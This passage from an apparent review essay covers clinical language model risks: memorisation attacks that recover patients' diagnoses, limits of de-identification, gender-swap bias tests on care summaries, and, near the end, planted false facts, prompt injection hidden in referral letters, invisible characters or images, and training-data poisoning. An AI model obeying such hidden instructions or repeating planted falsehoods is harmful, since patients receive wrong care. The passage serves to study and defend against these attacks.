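Much of what the model copied would tell an attacker very little about the patient, because clinical notes are full of standard wording such as "Negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". Ronaghi and colleagues therefore wrote rules that recognise headings, lists of absent symptoms, "last reviewed" lines and similar template text. They checked 200 passages by hand and found that the rules had correctly classified all 100 template passages and 94 of the 100 revealing ones.

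Template text made up 36% of the copied tokens in appointment details and about 87.5% in the review of systems, the part of a note that lists symptoms organ by organ. The researchers also searched every other patient's notes for each copied passage. They found 45% of the passages in at least one other patient's notes and 4.9% in the notes of more than 8,000 patients.

The true share of standard wording may be higher than 36%, because any standard wording the rules miss counts as revealing. One published example of a "revealing" passage describes a woman who takes two blood pressure drugs as directed and tolerates them well. The drugs are specific to her, but the rest reads like standard wording.

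Copying text from one note to the next spreads errors through a record, and it probably also makes leaks more likely, because models memorise repeated text more easily. Of the passages that were revealing and unique to one patient, 37.5% appeared in more than one of that patient's notes.

### Memory or a good guess?

A model can predict the right diagnosis without having memorised anything. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, with a model trained on sequences of diagnosis, drug and test codes without free text. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. It also predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old with little on record besides a history of falls, which is harder to explain. To check for memorisation, they changed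 the patient's age. If the prediction disappeared, they took this as a sign that the model had memorised that individual, although a disease that is more common at some ages would produce the same result.

Ronaghi and colleagues used a more direct control. For each diagnosis, they selected four groups of 100 patients: training patients with and without the diagnosis, and held-out patients with and without it. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. A model that only infers the diagnosis from what the attacker typed should score equally well on training and held-out patients, so a higher score on training patients points to memorisation.

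With public facts, the average AUROC was the same for training and held-out patients. Adding the name, or the name and medicines, produced a gap of only 0.02, but with appointment details the gap rose to 0.22. It was 0.32 for HIV, where the model did no better than chance on held-out patients, and 0.29 for abortion, where the held-out AUROC was about 0.62. Training and held-out patients were matched least closely for HIV, because the proportion of women differed noticeably between the two groups. This could distort the HIV gap somewhat but is unlikely to account for one this large.

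The LLM judge's positive labels needed human review. In a sample of 300 generated notes, the judge labeled 51 positive for the diagnosis, and a human reader disagreed with 19 of those labels. In 15 of the 19, the judge had relied on symptoms alone, for example treating signs of worry as an anxiety disorder. The 33 positive labels that did not rest on symptoms alone were more reliable, but four of them were also wrong. A reviewer then reread all 1,084 symptom-only positives in the study and reversed 890 of them. The published results include these corrections, without which the study would have counted hundreds of false disclosures.

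### Thirty-one patients with HIV

The AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.82 cover only the notes in which the model asserted or denied the diagnosis. With appointment details, it did so in 76 of 200 notes for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV.

The published figures are detailed enough to work out the underlying counts. Of the 62 patients in the HIV calculation, 49 had HIV. The model attributed HIV to 31 of them and to none of the 13 others. When a test gives only yes or no, its AUROC is the average of the share of true cases it finds and the share of non-cases it clears:

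(31/49 + 13/13) / 2 = 0.816

The same method gives 58 of 64 patients with a past abortion, and one false attribution among the 12 without.

An attacker would also have to decide how to interpret notes that never mention the diagnosis. If those count as "no", the model identified 31 of the 91 training patients with HIV in the test (34%) and 58 of the 101 with a past abortion (57%), and the AUROCs fall to 0.67 and 0.78. This is still a serious leak, since an appointment reminder would be enough to expose a third of the patients with HIV, but it is much smaller than an AUROC of 0.82 suggests.

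The 100% PPV for HIV needs even more careful interpretation because the researchers deliberately overrepresented HIV patients in the test group. These patients made up 45.5% of the group, compared with 0.99% of the patients in the training data.

An attack that detects 80% of patients with HIV and wrongly flags 1% of those without it would have a positive predictive value (PPV) that depends on how common HIV is in the group. If 450 of 1,000 patients have HIV, the attack would flag 360 of them and five or six others, so its PPV would be about 98%. If only 10 of the 1,000 have HIV, it would flag 8 of them and about 10 others, so its PPV would be about 45%.

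In the actual study, the model wrongly attributed HIV to none of the 109 training patients without it. That is reassuringly few, but it is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 3%. If 1% of patients have HIV and the model detects 34% of them, the PPV could be very different:

| False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 3% | 10% |

A sample of 109 is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. Testing a few thousand patients without HIV would narrow the range, and such patients are easy to find.

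The attack can do harm even when its PPV is low. At a PPV of 26%, a patient the attack flags is still 26 times as likely to have HIV as one picked at random. Attackers rarely pick targets at random, and one who already suspects the diagnosis starts from a higher probability. Someone wrongly identified as having HIV can also lose a job or a relationship.

### Three passes through the notes

Ronaghi and colleagues present their results as evidence that such leaks can happen, not as an estimate of how large they usually are. They caution that the notes were identifiable, whereas many developers remove names first, and that all the patients had sensitive diagnoses. The study also covers only one set of notes and one model, a base model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Such training might make the model less likely to continue a note word for word,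 or more likely to answer a request for someone's diagnosis.

The training record suggests another reason. The model's error on held-out patients' notes was lowest after the first pass through the data and rose after the second and third, while its error on the training notes kept falling, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The leakage results are for the model after three passes, but a developer who followed the common practice of keeping the version with the lowest held-out error would have used the one from after the first pass.

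Stopping training early probably helps, but it does not prevent memorisation. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025; published in *Nature Communications*, June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models to suggest diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale. One model was copying substantially more of its training text by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its error on held-out records kept falling until the seventh pass, when its diagnostic accuracy also peaked. The most accurate version had therefore already memorised some of its training text.

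Li and colleagues assume the attacker has the beginning of a patient's record, which is a stronger assumption than having an appointment reminder. Given the first 500 tokens, one trained model scored 28% on the 30-token test. The same model scored 7% without the extra training, so again some matches are not memorised. Across 10,000 outputs, the trained model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information that the researchers verified against the records. Of these, 2,212 were dates or ages, 901 were names and 79 were locations. The example given of a name is a doctor's, from the signing of a report, so it is unclear how many of the 901 were patients' names.

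Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of memorisation in medical models: beneficial, such as accurate recall of a treatment guideline; uninformative, which covers disclaimers and other standard text; and harmful, which covers patient details. Further training does not reliably remove any of the three. In one test on clinical guidelines, 87% of the memorised passages were common to the versions before and after further training, although the overlap was smaller in other tests.

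### Random labels in 228,508 records

A study from Imperial College London, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues, 2026), found almost no leakage. The researchers trained a model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and tested it in three ways.

In the first test, the model received part of a patient's record and had to continue it. It did better on patients in its training data than on held-out patients, but by at most 0.7 percentage points.

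The second test used 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients diagnosed with depression. For each patient, the model received the shortest opening of the record that matched no other training patient's, and wrote 20 continuations. Depression appeared in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. Stibbe and colleagues warn that these similar rates do not rule out memorisation, because the openings were deliberately short and the diagnosis may come too late in the record for a continuation to reach it. In about a third of patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears more than 1,000 tokens into the record.

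The third test used a second model, trained on patient records that each ended with a canary, which was a label of A or B chosen at random. Nothing in a medical history can predict a random label, so a model that recovers the labels better than chance must have memorised something about individual patients. In every test based on real diagnoses, by contrast, a correct answer could be a good guess.

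The model recovered the labels of training patients with an AUROC of 0.549, compared with 0.500 for held-out patients. With so many patients, this small difference is clearly not due to chance, but it would be of little use to an attacker. The model assigned a probability above 75% to the correct label for only one training patient, and to the wrong label for one other.

A result this close to chance could also mean that the test does not work, so Stibbe and colleagues included a positive control, a case in which the test should find leakage. They trained the same kind of model on only 1,000 patients until it overfitted badly. This model recovered its training patients' labels with an AUROC of 1.000. On held-out patients, it often gave one label a very high probability but was right only half the time, so a model's confidence is not evidence of memorization.

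The canary labels are not medical information, so recovering them does not prove that an attacker could recover a diagnosis. A companion paper, *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (Stibbe, Ramnarayan and Faisal, 2026), shows that a model overfitted in this way also reproduces its training patients' medical events almost perfectly when given enough of a patient's record. The control therefore shows that the canary test detects severe memorisation. It is unknown whether a score of 0.549 corresponds to any leakage of real medical details.

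### Why the two studies disagree

| | Ronaghi and colleagues | Stibbe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Free-text notes | Coded events |
| Identifiers | Names and dates included | De-identified |
| Patients | 26,948 | 228,508 |
| Training tokens | 1.0 billion | 290 million |
| Model parameters | 9 billion | 49.5 million |

The results are compatible because the studies differ in almost every way that could affect leakage. Free text contains long, distinctive passages that a model can reproduce word for word, and an attacker can use the names in identifiable notes to find the right patient. Coded records use a vocabulary of about 4,500 tokens, and those in MIMIC contain no names.

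Model size probably matters too. Ronaghi and colleagues' model has about nine parameters for every token of training text, whereas Stibbe and colleagues' model has one for every six tokens, so it has far less room to store individual records. More repetition did not make up for this, even though the smaller model went through its data about 500 times before reaching its best version, assuming each training step used full-length sequences.

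Neither study shows which difference matters most. To find out, an experiment would have to change one difference at a time, for example by training the same 9-billion-parameter model on notes with and without names. Until that is done, the result from Imperial College should not reassure a hospital that plans to train a large model on its notes.

### What an average can hide

A membership inference attack tries to determine only whether a patient's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For example, anyone who knew how Ronaghi and colleagues chose their patients could conclude that a person in the training set had at least one of the six diagnoses.

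Attacks of this kind often look weak on average. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested a model that answers questions about patient records, using 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 others. The attack had an AUROC of 0.54. When they set it to flag only 1% of the pairs from outside the training data, it caught 1.46% of the training pairs, barely more than the 1% that guessing would catch.

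An average measure such as AUROC can miss a few patients who are badly exposed. If a model had perfectly memorised the canary labels of 1% of its patients and nothing about the rest, its AUROC would be only about 0.51, but in a dataset the size of MIMIC-IV more than 2,000 people would be affected. Stibbe and colleagues' count of high-probability labels is more reassuring than their AUROC because it shows that no such group existed for the canaries.

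According to Nature Asia (2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) examined seven large clinical datasets in a *Nature* paper, including medical images, heart tracings and health records, and found that membership inference attacks on the most vulnerable patients succeeded almost without error. Patients from underrepresented groups, such as people with rare diseases and racial minorities, were more exposed, and more patients became vulnerable as models got larger. Knolle and colleagues leave open whether the same patients are also more exposed to other attacks, such as extraction.

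In a statement, the researchers' university, TUM (2026), calls on developers to check the risk to each patient before releasing a model. It also recommends differential privacy, a family of methods that add random noise during training to limit how much any one patient's record can influence the model.

### Would removing the names be enough?

If the family practices had removed names and dates before training, the attack that used appointment details would have lost most of the information it needed to find a patient. *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy* (2025) summarises the two ways to de-identify records under HIPAA. Safe Harbor, which was used for MIMIC-IV, requires removing 18 listed identifiers. Expert Determination allows any method, provided an expert certifies that the risk of identifying a patient is minimal.

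Software does most of the removal, and its performance varies. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a case in which a model trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another, while simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. High scores can also be misleading. *Morpheus* (2026), which evaluates a tool for Greek records, discusses a study in which a language model removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German letters. The study counted only details such as the patient's name, date of birth and address, and left out visit dates and clinicians' names, which Ronaghi and colleagues' attacker used.

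Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Paradox of De-identification* that even perfect removal of the listed identifiers is no longer enough, because the rest of a note also reveals who the patient is. For example, a note about a pregnant woman who enjoys dressage gives clues to her sex, age and probably her income. The details that make notes medically useful can therefore also help identify patients, and language models are good at picking up such patterns.

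Researchers used a standard tool to de-identify 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital. They then trained BERT to predict six facts from the notes: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance, and whether their local area is rich or poor, plus the year and month of the note. The model predicted the borough with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 when the identifiers were left in and 0.59 when it used only the diagnosis.

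Jiang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who uses these predictions to search a database of patients and picks a match at random. The best version of the attack found the right person 0.34% of the time, or about once in 300 attempts. That was about 37 times the 0.0091% success rate from guessing the most common value for each fact.

This shows that de-identified notes still carry information about identity, but not that most patients are easy to find. The attacker had a database covering all the patients, which Jiang and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. They treat the small gap between 0.78 and 0.83 as evidence that most of the risk comes from content that Safe Harbor allows, but some of the 0.78 may come from identifiers that the tool missed, such as the name of a Brooklyn clinic. The 0.59 from diagnosis alone supports their argument better, but it is a much weaker result.

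Their most alarming estimate, that accepting this risk would expose more than 800,000 people, does not hold up. They apply the 0.34% success rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities, but that rate depends on how many people match the predictions. The six facts allow 5,760 combinations, which would divide the hospital's patients into groups of about 30 on average. The same combinations would divide 278 million people into groups of about 48,000, and a random pick from such a group would almost never be right.

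HIPAA partly addresses the risk that de-identified notes could still identify a patient. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, and a hospital cannot rely on the method if it actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. Expert Determination goes further by requiring an expert to assess that risk. To be adequate, the assessment must cover what a language model can infer, which a checklist of identifiers does not measure.

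Li and colleagues' study provides some evidence of what de-identification would miss. They reviewed 200 outputs by hand and found 30 pieces of protected health information that their detection tool had overlooked, but 23 of these were the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers. They also found 98 other details that might be sensitive, including addictions, family circumstances and test results. Most of these would remain in a de-identified note, and removing them all would leave little for a medical model to learn from. Ronaghi and colleagues suggest repeating their matched comparison on a model trained on de-identified notes, which could help to show whether an attacker could still connect such details to a person.

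## Changing only the patient's gender in care records

Older people in England get long-term care according to need, and care managers judge that need partly from written notes. If a model that summarises the notes understates women's problems, women could get less help than men in the same condition. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this at the London School of Economics (LSE). He took real notes from a London council, changed the gender of the person they describe, and compared four models' summaries of the two versions. This experiment makes the same change in every record, whereas the bias test in DAS searched for the label most likely to change a model's answer.

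### From Mrs Smith to Mr Smith

The test rests on a definition known as counterfactual fairness. A model is fair to a person if its output would be the same had that person's gender been different and everything else stayed as it was:

P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | A = a, X = x) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | A = a, X = x)

Here A is the person's gender, a is its actual value, a′ is the other value, X is everything else in the notes, and Ŷ is the model's output. The equation compares probabilities because a single pair of summaries, as in the Mrs Keller example, may differ by chance.

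Rickman started with the records of 3,046 older adults and extracted the passage in which a social worker describes the person's needs. He kept passages of 200 to 500 words (longer ones exceeded his computer's memory) and dropped duplicates. He also dropped notes that would not describe a comparable situation if the gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

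Meta's Llama 3 first copied each note with the spelling corrected, then produced a version with the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "woman" became "man". A program compared the two versions, ignoring gendered words, and discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length. This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women. Two models from 2019 (BART and T5) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma) then summarised both versions under six length limits, producing 29,616 summaries.

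Llama 3 therefore prepared the material for a test that was also used to evaluate it. It may summarise its own wording more consistently than other models do, which would make its result look better than it should. A simple word-replacement program would have avoided this doubt, though it would probably have made clumsier swaps.

### What Gemma left out

In one pair of summaries, Gemma described an 84-year-old man living alone as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It wrote of the same patient as a woman, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man went into hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

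To find out whether such pairs were flukes, Rickman counted words on several themes in all the summaries.

| Model | Physical health words, women / men | Mental health words, women / men |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |
| Gemma | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 |

Gemma used about 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health for men than for women, and these differences are statistically significant. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure. The older models showed a few, such as T5 describing men as "happy" more often (472 times, against 346 for women).

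Gemma's word choice in its summaries differed by the patient's gender. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 were about men. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. But "able" was also more common for men, at 848 uses against 689, so Gemma did not simply describe men as less capable. The largest gap was in the word "text", which appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men, because Gemma often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes". In a summary limited to 50 tokens, such a phrase takes up room that could have gone to a diagnosis.

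The average effect is small. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender, so the gap in words about physical health is one word for every five or six summaries. "Complex" appeared in at most 4.5% of the men's summaries and 2.8% of the women's. The published examples are therefore not typical pairs. However, omitting a single diagnosis can matter, because a care manager reads one person's summary at a time.

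Rickman also checked whether Gemma was adding illnesses to men's summaries or omitting them from women's. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary contained a term that was not in the note, so the differences were mainly omissions.

Rickman's third measure, sentiment, is weaker evidence. Two programs that rate how positive a text is both scored Gemma's summaries of men as more negative, but their scores barely correlated (0.09). Rickman had already rejected a third program because it rated the original notes differently when only the gender changed. If he had used it, he might have mistaken its bias for a language model's.

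### Is it gender, or any change at all?

Sex legitimately affects some medical decisions, which complicates tests that ask a model for a diagnosis or an urgency level. Summaries are easier to judge because a good summary should keep the same facts whichever gender the note gives. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, excludes pregnancy and complaints such as ovarian or prostate disease to avoid this problem. It also tests gender and name separately. One version changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to male but keeps the name, and another keeps her female but renames her Aaliyah, to show whether the name alone changes the triage level.

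Random variation is another possible explanation. Rickman ran the models at their default settings, which produce different summaries on each run, and he did not summarise the same version twice at the same length to measure this variation. This is less of a problem than it was for the changed answers in DAS, because chance should add health words to women's summaries about as often as to men's, and Gemma's differences mostly favoured men. A repeat with about 400 synthetic notes also gave similar results for both Gemma and Llama 3. However, the p-values for the themes are probably too small, because the test treats every word as separate evidence and six summaries of one note are likely to repeat the same words.

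The bias test in DAS lacks a control for harmless rewording, which can also change a model's answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender unchanged, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without this second test, the first result would have looked like gender bias.

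Running the original prompt several times does not solve this problem. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of model, question and edit. In 14, the edit changed the answers more than random variation would, but in only two of those did it also change them more than a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the text.

A model can be biased even if changing the patient's gender alters its answers no more often than paraphrasing does. Paraphrases might push answers in both directions, while changing a man to a woman always pushes them towards less care. The share of changed answers could be the same, but only the second effect is unfair. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring direction as well. When they changed the gender in biographies of professors and nurses, Qwen3-32B changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase,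 but making the person female consistently lowered the odds it gave to "professor". Rickman's word counts do show direction, which is one reason to take them more seriously than a count of changed answers.

Testing thousands of words also produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 comparisons with no real difference would still yield about 50 "significant" results. Rickman used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, but some real differences fail this stricter test. BART used "unwise" 12 times about women and 5 times about men. That difference is not significant, but a care manager might still treat a woman differently after reading that she makes unwise decisions about her care.

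### Labels, typing errors and capital letters

Other researchers have asked models for decisions instead of summaries. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports on an experiment by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, that tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions with different sociodemographic labels, for a total of over 1.7 million outputs. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the label was Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. The excess of mental health assessments was six- to sevenfold for LGBTQIA+ labels. The models recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labeled high-income.

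Some of this variation may be defensible, since a patient with nowhere to live may need a different plan. But neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences overall, and a sixfold excess seems hard to justify. A model may also treat a label as relevant just because it was included in the case, whereas in Rickman's notes gender appears only in ordinary names, titles and pronouns. Adding a label that should never matter, such as left-handedness, would show how much of the effect comes from labelling itself.

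Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed how patients write as well as who they are. They took about 200 messages from cancer patients and Reddit users, altered each in nine ways, and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. Llama 3 then sorted each reply by whether it told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or have tests. The researchers reran the unaltered messages and subtracted the changes in advice that occurred anyway. The table shows results for seven of the nine alterations, in percentage points above that baseline.

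| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly advised to manage at home |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful language ("wow", "really") | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language ("maybe", "I think") | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

Swapping the gender changed the advice only slightly more often than typing errors did, and the margin of error on both figures is about three points. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that much of what looks like sensitivity to gender is sensitivity to any edit. Such sensitivity is still a safety problem, because patients make typing errors, and some of the altered messages led the model to advise staying at home when clinicians thought the patient needed care. Gourabathina and colleagues present the results as evidence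 of general brittleness and do not claim that a given edit will reliably shift the advice in one direction.

They also report that extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. This comparison uses messages from different people, so it is not counterfactual. The women and men may have written about different complaints, and the gap could reflect those differences as much as gender.

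Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students and concluded that changes of gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'. In a direct reply, Yang and colleagues reran the gender and style tests on two Llama models, using paraphrases as the baseline. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model and none for gender. But with just 100 cases, they could have missed a modest effect.

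### Newer models

Rickman's study tested the first generation of Gemma. Google responded that the model is now in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. In LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, Rickman acknowledges that the problems he highlights are in one model, but argues that all such systems need rigorous testing because more are coming into use.

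Tests of more recent models mostly find small effects or none. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in November, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Beam, an open model released in October. The models read up to 56 invented pain cases, each with eight combinations of race and sex, which were either stated or suggested by the patient's name. In the main analysis, none of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, about 69 would be expected to pass the 5% threshold by chance. On the 50 cases written by clinicians, they could rule out a difference in pain ratings of more than a quarter of a point out of ten in 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids are less certain, and a smaller study in the same paper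 could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

The choice of model affected the answers far more than the patient's identity did. Depending on the model and its settings, the White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses. But Young and Matthews did not test the newest flagship models. They also asked for short structured answers about pain, which could not have revealed omissions like those in Gemma's summaries.

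The results for emergency triage look less reassuring. Young and Matthews cite their own earlier audit, in which swapping the patient's gender changed the decisions of five proprietary models in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases. These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the same models change their decisions after a harmless edit.

Two studies of medical images and reports show how statistical significance can mislead. In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, labels for race or sex changed some of the recommendations that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made from 705 dental X-rays. The effects remained significant after correction, but the largest on any graded scale was less than 6% of the distance between two categories. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*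 reports four significant racial differences in diagnostic accuracy among text-only models (three for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash). It made 108 such comparisons, and we would expect about five to be significant by chance.

### Skewed synthetic patients

Hospitals and councils that want to repeat Rickman's test can use his published code and synthetic notes, since privacy law prevents him from sharing the real ones. Synthetic records can also be biased. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* examined records that seven models had written for 20 diseases. Five of the models got the balance of men and women significantly wrong for 17 or 18 of the diseases, but all five got it right for prostate cancer and for pre-eclampsia, which occurs only in pregnancy.

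Reasoning models also misrepresent patient demographics. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 36,000 patient descriptions covering 18 conditions. Compared with US statistics, o3-mini misrepresented the share of at least one racial group by more than 20% for 14 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 16. Both mostly overrepresented Black patients.

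A skewed mix of patients does little harm in a paired test, which compares each note with a copy that differs only in the patient's gender. The skew matters more when developers use synthetic records to train a model or to estimate how often it fails for each group, because rare combinations of patient and disease may hardly appear.

### From a summary to a care package

Rickman measured the wording of the summaries but did not test how they affected decisions about care. He argues, plausibly, that a man with a "complex medical history" may seem needier than a woman whose summary mentions only that she lives in a town house, and that visiting in person would only partly correct such impressions. A direct test would randomly give care managers the male or female summary of the same note and compare the hours of care they allocate.

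Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* reports that over half of English local authorities use language models for this work. That makes the question urgent, but it does not show that any of these authorities use the version of Gemma that Rickman tested.

Editing a finished note also leaves the earlier steps untested. A scribe's speech recognition might mishear some accents more often than others, and de-identification software might miss more surnames from some communities. Changing "Mrs" to "Mr" in a transcript cannot reveal either problem. Testers would need recordings of speakers from different groups and notes containing a wide range of names.

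## False details and hidden instructions placed in the record

Rickman's experiment changed the person in the notes but kept the medical facts the same. Models also fail when the facts are wrong. Someone can mislead a model by putting a false fact in a patient's record, hiding an instruction in a document or message it reads, or corrupting its training text.

A false fact can mislead a model because the model has only the record and cannot examine the patient. Most entries are true, so a model that doubted all of them would be useless. The false fact may be an honest mistake. If a typist files another patient's kidney result under Mrs Keller, the chart summary will be just as wrong as if someone had put it there deliberately. Spelling mistakes alone do less harm. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, garbled the input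 to three models and found that performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it can treat planted data as instructions (*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*). The sender of a referral letter can try this without access to the hospital's systems. Staff may never see the instruction, because it can be hidden in invisible characters, a file's metadata or an image (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*). *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that ordinary data tampering can have the same effect if a program later pastes the altered data into a prompt.

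Corrupting a model's training data works as an attack because training does not check whether the text is true. The resulting errors can appear in answers about any patient, and nobody will find the cause by reviewing that patient's record.

| What the person plants | Who could do it | Who is at risk | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact in a record | Typist, patient, member of staff | Usually one patient | In the record |
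| Hidden instruction | Sender of a letter, intruder | Any patient for whom the model reads the document | In the document, perhaps invisibly |
| False training text | Publisher of web pages, employee of a supplier | Anyone the model advises on that topic | In the training data |

### One invented detail per case

For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or X-ray sign, or disease. Physicians checked the cases. The researchers then ran six models on them at default settings, with a cautionary prompt, and with the temperature set to zero. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by explaining a disease that doesn't exist.

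This design makes grading much easier than in most hallucination tests. Any explanation of a non-existent disease must be wrong, so graders don't have to decide whether a plausible medical claim is true. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used the same design for 45 of their 100 orthodontics questions.

On average, the models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases. The rate fell to 44% with the cautionary prompt, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference, perhaps because the model's most probable words are the start of an explanation.

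The study's abstract and Mount Sinai's press release are both slightly misleading. The abstract gives a range of 50% to 82% "across models and prompting methods", which cannot include the cautionary prompt, since GPT-4o's error rate with that prompt was 23%. In the press release, one of the researchers says the prompt cut errors "nearly in half", but the average error rate fell by only a third.

The warning prompt is easy to add, but it may make a model treat true details as doubtful. The test could not measure how often this happens because every case contained an invented detail. A fair test would also include real diseases that are rare enough to sound invented.

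The word "hallucination" can mislead here too, because a chart summariser that simply repeats an invented test result is faithful to its source. Checking the summary against the record would not reveal the error. Testers who plant false details should therefore count separately how often a model repeats the detail, elaborates on it or flags it as doubtful.

A later study by the same group used text closer to what a summariser reads. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how the researchers added one false recommendation to real discharge summaries from MIMIC. They tested nine models with more than a million prompts, which covered these notes and other material. In one example, the false recommendation was that patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet should drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

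### False rules with an official source

The models Omar and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones are still easy to mislead. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 configurations of models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It added one false sentence supporting a wrong answer to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Of the answers that had been correct, 51.5% became wrong, even though each question was attempted only once, whereas the DAS attacker could keep trying.

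Random variation cannot explain much of this. In 45.4% of cases, the models switched to the exact answer that the false sentence supported, leaving only about six points for all other errors.

The sentence made 18.5% of correct answers wrong when it was presented as the patient's own belief, 65.2% when it was stated plainly, and 69.5% when it was attributed to an authority such as a guideline or discharge note. A false line in a hospital letter is therefore likely to do more damage than a patient's mistaken remark. Invented exceptions to a rule and altered numerical thresholds were the most effective kinds of false content.

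Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable. Clinicians and clinical researchers who reviewed 89 of the items judged the original answer still correct in only 84%. A chart would also usually contain some evidence for the correct answer. When the researchers supplied a true sentence supporting that answer, along with a false one for every other option, the failure rate fell to 18.7%.

The abstract also reports that 34 of the 89 model responses the panel reviewed (38.2%) could cause serious harm. But 75 of the 89 (84%) were wrong, compared with 62% in the main test. The panel probably saw an unusually high share of failures, so the 38.2% does not show how often a false sentence leads to a dangerous answer.

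### Instructions in messages and documents

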